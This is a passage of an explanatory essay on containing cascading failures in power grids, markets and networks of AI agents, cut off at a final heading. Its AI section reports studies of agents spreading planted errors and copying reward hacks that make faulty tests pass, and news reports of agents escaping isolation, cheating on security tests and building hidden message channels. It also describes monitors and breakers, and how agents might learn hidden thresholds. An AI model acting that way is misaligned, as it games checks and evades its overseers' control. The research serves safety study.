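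The automatic cuts worked much better when Europe's grid split into three in November 2006. The western part was short of about 9,000 megawatts. Relays cut off about 17,000 megawatts, roughly a tenth of its demand, and the rest of the supply continued. The cut was nearly twice the initial shortage because wind farms and small power stations disconnected themselves as the frequency fell, many of them on settings that their owners had chosen with only their own equipment in mind. In the north-eastern part, which had too much power, disconnected wind farms later reconnected automatically and added to the surplus.

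The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with too much voltage, which none of the defences against a shortage could correct. In its final report, published in 2026, the expert panel appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, blamed a combination of causes, including power oscillations, weak voltage control and plants that disconnected quickly. Around noon, the voltage and power flows on the Spanish grid began to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations partly by reducing exports to France, but the measures they took also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, power plants in southern Spain, mostly solar, began to disconnect, and the grid lost about 2,000 megawatts of generation in some 20 seconds.

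Relays at those plants were protecting equipment from high voltage, but at least some acted while the main transmission grid was still below its permitted ceiling of 435 kilovolts. Many of the plants had been holding the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it up and set off others. The loss of so many plants then made the frequency fall, and relays cut off customers as designed. This could not stop the cascade, because it reduced the power carried by high-voltage lines, which tends to raise their voltage. At 12:33:21 the main lines to France opened, and three seconds later mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. Power returned across Portugal soon after midnight and across Spain by about four in the morning.

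Opening the border lines protected most of France, where a disturbance that had brought down two countries reached only a small part of the south-west. It also cut the peninsula off from outside help, although by then its grid probably could not have been saved.

The difference between 2006 and 2025 lies mostly in what had failed. In 2006 the islands had a shortage or surplus of power, which the breakers detected through the frequency. In 2025 the breakers that acted first measured the voltage at single plants, and their action made the voltage worse everywhere else. The 2003 blackout was similar, because each relay protected its own equipment by shifting the problem to neighbouring equipment.

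### Where to set the threshold

A cut-off trips needlessly if its threshold is too low and acts too late if it is too high. The Dow's 4.5 percent halt in 1997 and China's 5 percent halt were too tight for their markets, while the 10 percent threshold did not trigger a halt in May 2010. Ohio's backup relays tripped too readily, but no trigger was set to cut off customers in time, which could have saved the grid.

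After 2003, North American rules generally required companies to set such relays so that a line stays connected until it carries at least 150 percent of its highest rating. As a result, the companies lost some protection against distant faults and had to find other ways to detect them.

Setting every device to the same threshold creates a risk of common-mode failure, in which many devices switch off together. German rules once required rooftop solar panels to shut off when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 cycles a second. This did no harm while there were few panels. But by about 2011, a modest surplus of power could have pushed the frequency to that level and switched off roughly 9,000 megawatts at once, three times what Europe's operators hold in reserve. Germany had to pay for new settings on several hundred thousand installations.

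In markets, the best threshold also depends on what traders expect. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, modelled investors who might sell early for fear of having to queue behind others in a later crisis. If a crisis is happening now, the breaker should be loose, so that people who need to sell can. If a later crisis is fairly likely, a tight breaker helps by blocking early selling. But if a later crisis is possible but unlikely, a tight breaker makes things worse, because it limits how much early sellers can lose and so leads more people to sell early. They thought this last case fitted China.

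Chen advised wider thresholds for volatile markets, the opposite of what a worried regulator will want. He also thought that the fall in price alone was a poor trigger and that regulators should look for direct signs of a market breaking down. The five-second pause in Chicago did something like this, since it responded to stop orders setting one another off and ignored how far the market had fallen that day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt that depends on how violently the price is swinging, which weakens the magnet effect in the paper's model. A better trigger does not solve every problem, though. Winkelmann (2025) found that after news tripped the exchange's short pauses in E-minis, prices tended to overshoot the level that the news justified.

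### The same day without the breaker

We can't observe what would have happened on 18 March 2020 without the breaker. Breakers act only on bad days, so comparing halt days with ordinary ones makes every breaker look harmful. Comparing the minutes before and after a halt makes nearly every breaker look helpful, because extreme moments tend to pass. The most informative studies use other comparisons, such as China's period without a breaker or the three American funds that hold the same shares.

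Cut-offs are easier to test in power grids than in stock markets. Engineers can simulate a past blackout, change one relay and see what happens, which is how the task force arrived at its figure of 1,500 megawatts. Changing the relay does not change the physical laws that govern the current. Anyone simulating a market has to guess how people would have behaved under a different rule, and in the magnet effect the rule itself changes their behaviour.

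Even so, the famous cases give a skewed picture of relays, because investigators write long reports when relays spread a failure but not when a relay disconnects a line hit by a branch and the lights stay on. Most of the cascades that Dobson and colleagues counted stopped in the first round, and no one knows how many of those would have gone further if the relays had been set differently.

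## Can errors be contained among AI agents that work together?

AI agents are programs in which an AI model works through a task step by step, uses software tools such as search engines, and often passes part of the work to other agents. It is hard to build an automatic breaker for them because no instrument can measure whether a sentence is true, as a relay measures current or an exchange measures price. In laboratory tests, a filter that held back doubtful messages contained most planted errors, while labelling an error and leaving it for other agents to read was much less effective. Researchers know far less about agents in everyday use.

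### How one agent's mistake becomes another's input

Suppose four agents write a report on a company's finances. The first finds the company's filings, the second copies out the revenue and profit, the third calculates trends, and the fourth writes the summary. If the second misreads a figure in thousands as millions, the third will do its arithmetic correctly but get the wrong trend, and the fourth will report it. The third and fourth agents don't open the filing, and the wrong figure has the same format as the right ones. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division of work to show what agents can do together that none could do alone.

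An agent can pass on an error without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or would no longer hold without it. By that definition, the fourth agent has adopted the misread figure even if its summary mentions only the trend.

These errors could have physical consequences. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant in an electricity company's control room. It draws on a corrupted document and recommends a dangerous switching operation that looks routine. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment.

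Errors among AI agents that work together spread as contact cascades, from one agent to the agents that read its messages, so cutting links should lower the spread number, R. But people link agents because the links can improve the agents' work.

### How many links should each agent have?

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) weigh the benefit of links between agents against the danger of contagion. In their example, 32 agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each agent working alone is right 65 percent of the time. Each agent then reads the answers of the agents it is linked to and goes with the majority, counting its own answer. With two links per agent, the majority is right about 72 percent of the time. With four links, it is right 76 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent takes 16 links.

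Suppose one agent asserts something false. R is the number of links times the exposure times the susceptibility. Exposure is the average number of times the claim crosses a given link before the sender corrects itself. Susceptibility is the probability that an agent that receives the claim adopts it and passes it on. With 16 links, an exposure of 0.12 and a susceptibility of 1/3, R is 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64, so the error tends to die out. If the susceptibility is 2/3, R is 1.28 and the error can grow.

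| Susceptibility | R with 16 links | Most links that keep R below 1 | Designs that meet both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 (everyone linked) | 16 to 31 links each |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16 to 24 links each |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 | None |

Rearranging the links does not make the two goals compatible in the last row. Niu and colleagues prove that if every agent has at least 16 links, R cannot be lower than in a network where each has exactly 16. The two goals become incompatible once susceptibility reaches about 0.52.

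The conflict depends on how much accuracy the designer demands. With 12 links each, the majority is right 87 percent of the time and R is 0.96 even at the highest susceptibility, though that is barely below 1. A designer could also keep the 16 links and lower the susceptibility, for example by having agents check a claim against its source before they use it.

The accuracy half of the calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Agents that run on the same model often won't, which is the common-mode problem again. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites research on a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If the 32 agents' answers overlapped that much, adding links might never bring them to 90 percent, and every link would still carry errors. The exposure of 0.12 is also illustrative rather than measured.

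### Simulations and a test with six agents

Niu and colleagues simulated the spread of a false claim in these 32-agent networks, with 500 runs for each combination of settings. They counted a cascade whenever at least seven agents adopted the claim. At a susceptibility of 1/3, cascades occurred in 4.6 percent of runs with 16 links and 19.6 percent of runs with 30. At 2/3, the figures were 26.6 and 58.4 percent. So even at the lower susceptibility, the design that meets both goals lets about one error in 22 reach seven or more agents.

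Another test used six copies of xAI's model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. One agent started with a false answer and passed it to its neighbours. Each neighbour had its own source, with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent, and the instructions put the reliability of a neighbour's report at 80 percent. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the false answer when each agent had two links, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five.

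The design fixed the share of exposed neighbours that adopted the false answer at one third, because two of the six stated reliabilities were below 80 percent and the model went with the higher number in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues therefore call the experiment a test of whether the model follows instructions. It confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it cannot show how readily agents believe errors when nobody has told them how much to trust each source. In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the false answer reached 20 percent of the other agents with two links and 33 percent with four or five.

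### A limit on messages instead of links

Extra links raise R in this model only because each one adds exposure. If each agent instead had a fixed message budget, with a total exposure of 1.8 to divide among its links, each link would carry about 0.11 with 16 links and 0.06 with 30. R would then be the susceptibility times 1.8, regardless of the number of links. It would be 0.6 at a susceptibility of 1/3 and 1.2 at 2/3.

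A cap on messages might therefore contain errors without removing any connections. But even with a fixed budget, the chance of a cascade in the simulations varied with the number of links, from 15.8 to 28.2 percent at the highest susceptibility, because R describes only how an outbreak starts. A budget also limits correct messages. An agent with 30 neighbours that seldom write to it does not really collect 30 answers, and the accuracy half of the calculation does not account for this.

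### Errors that start at a hub

Links are seldom spread evenly in real teams of agents, and many teams have a supervisor that hands out tasks to workers and collects the results. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in supervised teams built with two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. When the claim started with the supervisor, every agent adopted it. When it started with a worker, it reached 9.7 percent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI.

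A supervisor agent's errors spread more easily than a worker's because its messages go to every worker at once. A worker's message goes only to the supervisor, so the other workers never encounter that worker's error unless the supervisor adopts it. The supervisor is therefore a natural gap against its workers' errors, but nothing separates the workers from the supervisor's own errors.

Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks, which also included chains and teams where everyone reads everything, and the planted claim reached every agent in five of them. Some of those teams had an agent whose job was to review the others' work. When the researchers fitted a spreading model to the results, the estimated chance that an agent dropped the claim was between 0 and 2.5 percent per round. The model implies that in the fully shared layout, a single link would pass on the claim about 15 times before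 the sender dropped it, if the receiving agent were always one that had not yet picked it up. The figure for Niu and colleagues' safe design is 0.04. Xie and colleagues treat their version of R as a rough guide, since dividing by a number close to zero is unreliable. Still, the gap is so wide that the 32-agent example looks optimistic for teams like these.

### A filter between agents

Xie and colleagues then built a firewall for messages. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed. Confirmed claims go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter blocks the message and returns it with the evidence so the sender can rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the filter drops the claim, acting as a small automatic breaker. If the record doesn't settle a claim, the filter's response depends on its setting. The light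 setting lets these claims through with a warning tag, the middle one checks those that come from hubs, and the strict one checks them all.

The tests used one framework of each layout and compared the filter with three other defences. AI companies charge by the token, which is a chunk of text.

| Defence | Final result free of the planted error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
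|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% | 13,000 | 92 |
| Filter, light | 89% | 88% | 21,000 | 150 |
| Filter, middle | 93% | 91% | 31,000 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 58,000 | 218 |
| Guard that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 20,000 | 99 |
| Guard on who may pass work to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,000 | 65 |

The last two defences contained most errors but seldom left the team with a usable result. The filter seems to do better because it removes individual claims and lets the rest of the message through. Its strict setting used almost three times as many tokens as the light one and contained errors in another 5 percent of runs, so the light setting would probably suit most work.

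These figures are averages, and the filter did worse in some combinations. With LangGraph and one kind of planted message, the light setting kept the error out in only 58 percent of runs. The filter also checked claims against a store of facts that the researchers had supplied. Where the truth is not yet known, many claims would stay unsettled, and the light setting would let them through.

Xie and colleagues also switched off parts of the filter. When it could screen and check claims but not block them, only 3.1 percent of runs ended free of the error, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence. This version used more tokens than the other reduced versions they tried.

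Checking takes less work if it can focus on the agents that most affect how errors spread. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies these agents by running the same task with and without a planted error and measuring how much each agent amplifies or dampens the difference. It then combines these measurements along the paths that messages take to predict how far errors will spread through the team. Across six layouts and three open models of different sizes, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, compared with 0.47 for a standard statistical method. Giving extra evidence to the agent that the method picked out raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 percent more tokens. The tasks were question-answering exercises with known answers, and the method needs runs with and without a planted error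 before it can predict anything.

### Cheating in networks of 256

Agents can also pick up ways of breaking rules from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. The agents had to write short programs, and the tests for each program included a faulty one that correct code would fail. They were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Vaid counted it as cheating when an agent made the faulty test pass anyway, whatever its motive.

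When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw cheating code that the check had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, this time without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating may cluster for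 reasons other than copying, but the smaller experiments changed only what the record showed and found the same effect. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task.

Labelling cheats as rejected contained them poorly. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. When the automatic check did the labelling, most agents copied a rejected cheat. Vaid suggests that agents can still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. Xie and colleagues' filter similarly failed when it could not block. In both studies other agents could still read the error, so there was no gap. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

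Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned about the faulty test and the record had not labelled the cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning. In the large networks, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which amounts to a delay at the hub.

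Replacing an agent with a new one also seems to act as a gap. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated.

Vaid's results also depend on the model. Most of the agents (16,129) ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. If half of each agent's neighbours never copied a cheat, R would be half as large, so mixing models might work like a firebreak. The particular models would have to be tested first, though. Vaid mentions another study, of earlier models from the same two companies, in which the Anthropic model copied cheats far more often.

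### Breakers for markets of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind look further ahead, to large networks of agents that trade services with one another. They want these markets to run in a controlled environment separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with a monitored gate on every channel in or out. They admit that this would reduce the market's value, since agents earn money by affecting the outside world.

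The market would have automatic, graded circuit breakers. Software would watch for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. A mild breach would raise transaction costs for particular agents or parts of the market, or limit how often they could act. A severe one would pause all non-essential activity. The system would then send the anomaly for analysis and resume full operation only after somebody had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

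Firewalls would also divide the market into sections. For example, an agent in the section that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call an agent in the section that holds data.

The paper reports no experiment on this and describes its framework as meant for future networks. The nearest test is Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market. They first gave three AI models a fake news headline about a share they held, and all three sold the whole position. They then put hundreds of agents that decide the same way into the simulated market. With 400 of them, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Even without false news, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2 percent, the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3 percent.

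The pause that American exchanges apply to large companies' shares did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. All the agents' sell orders arrived within one decision cycle, so the fall was probably over before the rule's 15-second wait ended. Automatic halts that froze orders without consulting the AI model, together with fixed limits on losses, removed both the crash and the amplification. None of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a halt. The result supports halts that run outside the model and act faster than it does, though the researchers built theirs knowing which crash they had to stop.

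| Part of the proposal | Nearest test with AI agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Halting activity automatically | Wang and Saxena's simulated market | Worked, if the halt bypassed the model |
| Isolating a faulty message | Xie and colleagues' filter | Contained about nine errors in ten |
| Firewalls between sections | Vaid's networks, where neighbours shared neighbours or had scattered links | 26 percent cheated against 34, too few networks to be sure |
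| Slowing activity in grades | Apparently none | Unknown |
| Triggers based on transactions, resources or new tools | Apparently none | Unknown |
| Restarting safely after a halt | Apparently none | Unknown |

The triggers are the weakest part of these circuit breakers, because they measure how much agents are doing, and an error need not change that. In Vaid's networks, every agent submitted code once a round whether it cheated or not, so a breaker that counted transactions would have detected nothing while cheating nearly tripled. Such a breaker suits a sudden surge in orders, but catching a false claim that passes between agents at the normal pace requires checking the content of their messages.

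Agents might also learn to act before a halt, as traders do in the magnet effect. Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents, which should help at first. But after a few halts, agents that keep records might work out roughly where the threshold is.

A market-wide pause also needs somebody who can reach every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. A company that runs all the agents can stop them all. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, no single organisation can stop every agent. On the open internet there is no central authority, so nobody could operate the breaker.

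### From laboratory networks to working systems

Most of these networks are very small. Niu and colleagues used six agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) also used six, over five rounds and in three network shapes, and *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) used three. When Liu's three agents all read each other's output, the estimated spread number (R) for a bias in how they judged answers was 1.39, while the same agents in a chain damped the bias. With only three agents, an R above 1 means that each agent shifts a little and then the bias has no other agents to reach. Small networks can show whether an extra link increases or reduces spread, but not how large a cascade would become among thousands of agents.

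In most of the experiments, the researchers planted the first error, so they measured how far an error spreads once it exists. The harm in practice depends just as much on how often errors arise and how much damage each one does. An accounting team whose agents make one serious mistake a year may not need a filter that doubles the time every task takes. Vaid notes that nobody has measured how often a first cheat appears among agents in everyday use.

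Working conditions also differ from those in the tests. Thapa and colleagues point out that security research often assumes transparent models and offline testing, while operators of essential services run around the clock on old equipment and suppliers' models that they cannot inspect. An extra minute or two of filtering matters little when agents are writing a research report, but a great deal in a control room. But working agents can often check a claim directly, by running the code or reading the meter, which most of the test agents could not do. The laboratory figures could therefore be too high or too low.

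Some evidence on spreading comes from outside designed experiments. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the security tests during which OpenAI's models escaped their isolation. In their written reasoning, some agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. This looks like Vaid's result on a larger scale, but Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, doubts that anyone can yet tell how strong the influence was. An agent was unlikely to find the others' messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read them may have been the ones most likely to cheat anyway.

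The OpenAI case also shows that agents can create their own links, whereas all the network models assume that the designer decides which agents are linked. OpenAI's agents had no permitted way to talk to one another, so they used file names in a software store as a message board. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. A design that gives each agent 16 links offers little protection if agents can add more.

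A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 concludes that isolating agents can backfire. In the study, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, with a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs (Kumari 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). One agent found a way to trick the proof checker. Accepted proofs went into the library automatically, so other agents could read the trick there, and it spread in 27 minutes (Constantin 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). About 14 percent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter raised the alarm through the same channels that had spread the trick.

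According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the researchers argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and that monitored channels are safer. The evidence for this is weak, because all 100 agents had open channels and the comparison is with an accident at another company. The alarms also did not stop the trick from spreading. Vaid's experiments suggest that one reason is that a warning largely fails once the system has accepted a cheat. But monitored channels can be combined with gaps. If DeepMind's library had held back each proof until it passed a stricter check, the agents could have kept talking, and the trick would have had to spread through messages, where the agents raising the alarm could have seen at least some of it.

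## Why is it hard to work out the best place for a gap?

A planner with money for a few gaps has to choose among thousands of possible places, and the right one usually looks obvious only after an accident. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, it was the contractor's line that ran around the firewall. The choice is hard mainly because the best place depends on where the trouble will start, owners often do not know how their systems are connected, and the connections keep changing. Computation is a less serious problem. Nobody can compute the best choice exactly for most large networks, but quick approximate methods seem good enough for many purposes.

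### The Firebreak Problem

*The Firebreak Problem* (Barnetson, Burgess and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version of the choice. A fire breaks out at a known point of a network, and the planner can fortify k other points. The fire then reaches every point it can get to without passing through a fortified one. The question is whether some choice of k points cuts off at least t others from the fire. The fire can stand for anything that passes between neighbours, so the problem describes contact cascades. Overload cascades, which a gap can itself spread, are even harder.

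The best place for a gap is easy to find if the network is a tree, meaning it branches without forming a loop. Suppose the fire starts at a head office that reaches four branch offices through one gateway each, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 computers behind the gateways. A planner with two gaps should block the gateways to the 40 and the 30, which saves 70 computers. Blocking any point further out would save fewer.

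Loops spoil this method, because a fire that meets a gap on one route can arrive by another. The value of a gap then depends on where the other gaps are. If two corridors lead to one wing of a building, closing both saves the whole wing, but closing only one saves none of it. A planner who adds gaps one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most at that step, might never close either corridor. *Limiting Disease Spreading in Human Networks* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which blocking a certain point saves either one other point or nearly the whole network, depending on what else is blocked.

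The planner could instead try every combination. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 points from 100, and a computer that checked a million of them a second would take 200 days. With 200 points to choose from, it would take about 700 years.

Barnetson and colleagues prove that the Firebreak Problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody has a method that finds the answer quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all the others, including a version of the search for the shortest delivery route. Researchers have looked for one for more than half a century, and most doubt that it exists. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms for one NP-complete problem that are much faster in the worst case than a standard assumption allowed. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really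 Find The Best Answer?* explains that such an improvement does not by itself speed up practical work or settle whether a truly fast method exists.

NP-completeness concerns methods that must work for every network of a given kind, so the difficulty depends on the kind. Barnetson and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a core where every point links to every other and outlying points that link only to the core. The same is true of networks made of two groups with links only between the groups, such as buyers and sellers. The problem is easy for trees, for networks that are nearly trees, and for networks where no point has more than a fixed number of links. The last case is easy because the planner never needs more gaps than the burning point has links. If that point has four links, four gaps around it stop the fire completely. If the planner has only three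 gaps, a computer can try every set of three. A network of 1,000 points has about 166 million such sets, which a computer can check in a few minutes.

That shortcut no longer works when the fire might start in many places. *A graph theoretical approach to the firebreak locating problem* (Demange, Di Fonso and colleagues, 2021) models a landscape as areas that each have a value and a chance of catching fire. The planner must use a fixed budget to cut links along which fire spreads, so that as little value as possible is lost on average. This problem is NP-complete even on a flat map where each area borders at most four others, every area is worth the same, and every cut costs the same. It becomes easy again on some tree-shaped networks if the planner knows for certain which areas will catch fire.

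If the fire crosses each border only with some probability, even the expected loss under a given plan can be too hard to compute exactly, so planners have to estimate it. Demange and colleagues note that people who build real firebreaks rely on statistics of past fires and expert opinion.

### How good are the quick answers?

The hardness results are about finding the best answer and proving that it is the best, and a planner may not need to do either. Eurasia Review gives the example of a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer. But by June 2003 researchers knew that a better route could save less than a hundredth of one percent of the distance, so a traveller could have used Helsgaun's route without waiting for the proof.

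*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods for placing gaps on 185 networks, ranging in size from 14 points to 1.7 million. Each method had to disconnect points one after another until the largest connected piece held at most a tenth of the original network.

| How the method picks the next point | Share of points disconnected (median network) |
|---|---|
| At random | 77% |
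| Most links, ranked once at the start | 20% |
| Most links, ranked again after every removal | 16% |
| Most links within the part that still has loops (a method called CoreHD) | 11% |

CoreHD typically took less than two seconds. Machine-learning methods did no better overall, and one that uses a large language model typically took more than an hour and finished only about half of the networks.

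The methods can only be ranked against one another, since nobody knows the true minimum number of removals for the larger networks. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling*, report that the leading methods usually differ by only a percentage point or two. On one kind of random network, their method disconnected 19.1 percent of points and CoreHD 19.3 percent, a smaller difference than the variation between one random network and the next. The agreement might mean that all the good methods are close to the minimum, or that they all fall short for the same reason. I would lean towards the first explanation if the methods had less in common, but most of them break the loops first and then divide what remains. In Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay's tests, breaking the loops took 86 to 90 percent of the removals.

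 Breaking loops also takes so many removals in densely connected networks that methods of this kind compete well only on sparse ones.

Some quick methods have a guaranteed minimum performance. *Edge Deletion Algorithms for Minimizing Spread in SIR Epidemic Models* (2020) analyzes cutting links one at a time, always choosing the cut that helps most. In one model of how the disease spreads, this method achieves at least about 63 percent of the best possible reduction in infections on two standard kinds of random network. In a second model, the guarantee applies only to a stand-in for the number of infections.

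A planner also has to choose a method that suits the budget. CoreHD typically caused the largest single break in the network after removing about 9.6 percent of points, shortly before reaching the target at 10.7 percent. A planner who followed its list and ran out of money halfway might have done little to break up the network. Another method in the comparison, Explosive Immunization, needed 11.9 percent to reach the target but broke the network up earlier, so it would be safer for someone unsure of next year's funding.

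No electricity company would permanently disconnect a tenth of its substations, so these lists are more useful for placing firewalls or automatic breakers than permanent gaps. The benchmark also treats the loss of every point as equally serious and gives connections no value, although links between AI agents, for instance, can make their answers more accurate.

### When the forecast is wrong

A planner rarely knows where a fire will start and at best has a forecast. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied what happens to a system designed closely around such a forecast. Their model is a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each site is either empty or planted with a tree. A spark lands on one site, with known odds for each. If it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer wants to maximize the average number of trees left after the fire.

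Carlson and Doyle planted the trees one at a time, putting each where it most raised the expected number of surviving trees. This produced patches of trees separated by firebreaks, with smaller patches where sparks were more likely. On average, more than 90 percent of the grid still had trees after the fire. A randomly planted forest does much worse, because above a certain density nearly all the trees join into one patch.

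The designed forest works well only as long as sparks tend to land where the designer expected. If the designer planned for sparks concentrated in one area and they fall evenly instead, a fire twice as large as another is also twice as likely. Carlson and Doyle call this condition highly optimized tolerance, meaning that a system copes very well with the problems its designers expected but badly with others. The power grid is their real example. It withstands most disturbances but occasionally collapses after a trivial one. They also warn that their model is at best "remotely connected with forest management".

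A small example shows how much a wrong forecast can increase losses. A planner has ten firebreaks to divide between two regions. The fire has a 0.9 probability of starting in the first region and 0.1 in the second. Each region's expected loss is its probability divided by its number of firebreaks, so a second firebreak halves the loss, but a tenth barely reduces it.

The best plan divides the firebreaks in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. The square root of 0.9 is three times that of 0.1, so the first region gets 7.5 firebreaks and the second gets 2.5 (half a firebreak can be a narrower one). The expected loss is 0.9/7.5 + 0.1/2.5 = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. An even split gives an expected loss of 0.9/5 + 0.1/5 = 0.20.

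If the odds are reversed, the "best" plan loses 0.1/7.5 + 0.9/2.5 = 0.37, while the even split still loses 0.20. Compared with the even split, the "best" plan therefore loses 0.04 less if the forecast is right and 0.17 more if it is reversed. The two plans have the same expected loss when the chance of a reversal is 3 in 16, or about 19 percent.

A planner with that much doubt can do better than either by including the doubt in the forecast. This lowers the probability for the first region from 0.9 to 0.75, and the best split becomes about 6.3 and 3.7.

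| Firebreaks in each region | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if the odds are reversed | Average with a 19% chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 and 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 6.3 and 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The example simplifies a model from Manning, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, which covers any number of regions. They add that nobody can compute the perfect layout for large grids, but many different approximate searches have led to similar layouts. So the difficulty of the computation matters less here than the odds that go into it.

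There is some evidence that real systems resemble these designs. In records of forest fires, a fire a hundred times larger is only about ten times rarer. Manning and colleagues' version of the model predicts this pattern when firebreaks are scarce, and they report a similar match for power cuts. This evidence is weak, though, because other processes with no designer produce similar patterns.

A forecast can also be wrong about the kind of failure. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, relays were set to respond to a shortage of power, but the problem was too much voltage.

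### Giving up some average yield to avoid ruin

Even when the forecast is correct, a design that minimizes the average loss loses the most in the rarest fires. In the two-region example, the 7.5 and 2.5 split loses 0.13 if the fire starts in the first region and 0.40 if it starts in the second. The average is low only because the second case is rare. The same happens on a larger scale in the forest model, where the ideal patch is four times larger in an area where sparks are eight times less likely, so fires there burn more.

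Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, compare this to a gambler staking everything on each favourable bet. This strategy maximises expected winnings but is certain to ruin a gambler who plays for long enough.

One remedy is to penalize large losses more than in proportion to their size. On one such scale, losing 90 percent of the forest is about 140 times as bad as losing half, and losing all of it is infinitely bad. The designer then chooses the layout with the lowest average penalty instead of the highest average yield. This moves some firebreaks to areas where fires are unlikely, which makes the largest patches smaller.

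Caution reduced the average number of surviving trees only slightly in their simulation of a forest with 128 by 128 sites. The design with the highest average left trees on 90.4 percent of the sites. The design on the scale just described left 90.0 percent, and a still more cautious one left 88.8 percent. Both cautious designs made very large fires much rarer and ruled out the loss of the whole forest. Newman and colleagues say the reduction could be larger in other models, for example where firebreaks take up a lot of land.

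They also expected the cautious design to hold up better when the forecast is wrong or a firebreak has a hole, because any fire that escapes has a smaller patch to burn. They did not test this, but the two-region example offers limited support for it. The split of 6.3 and 3.7 cuts the loss from an unexpected fire in the second region from 0.40 to 0.27, and raises the average loss only from 0.16 to 0.17.

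### Links missing from the map

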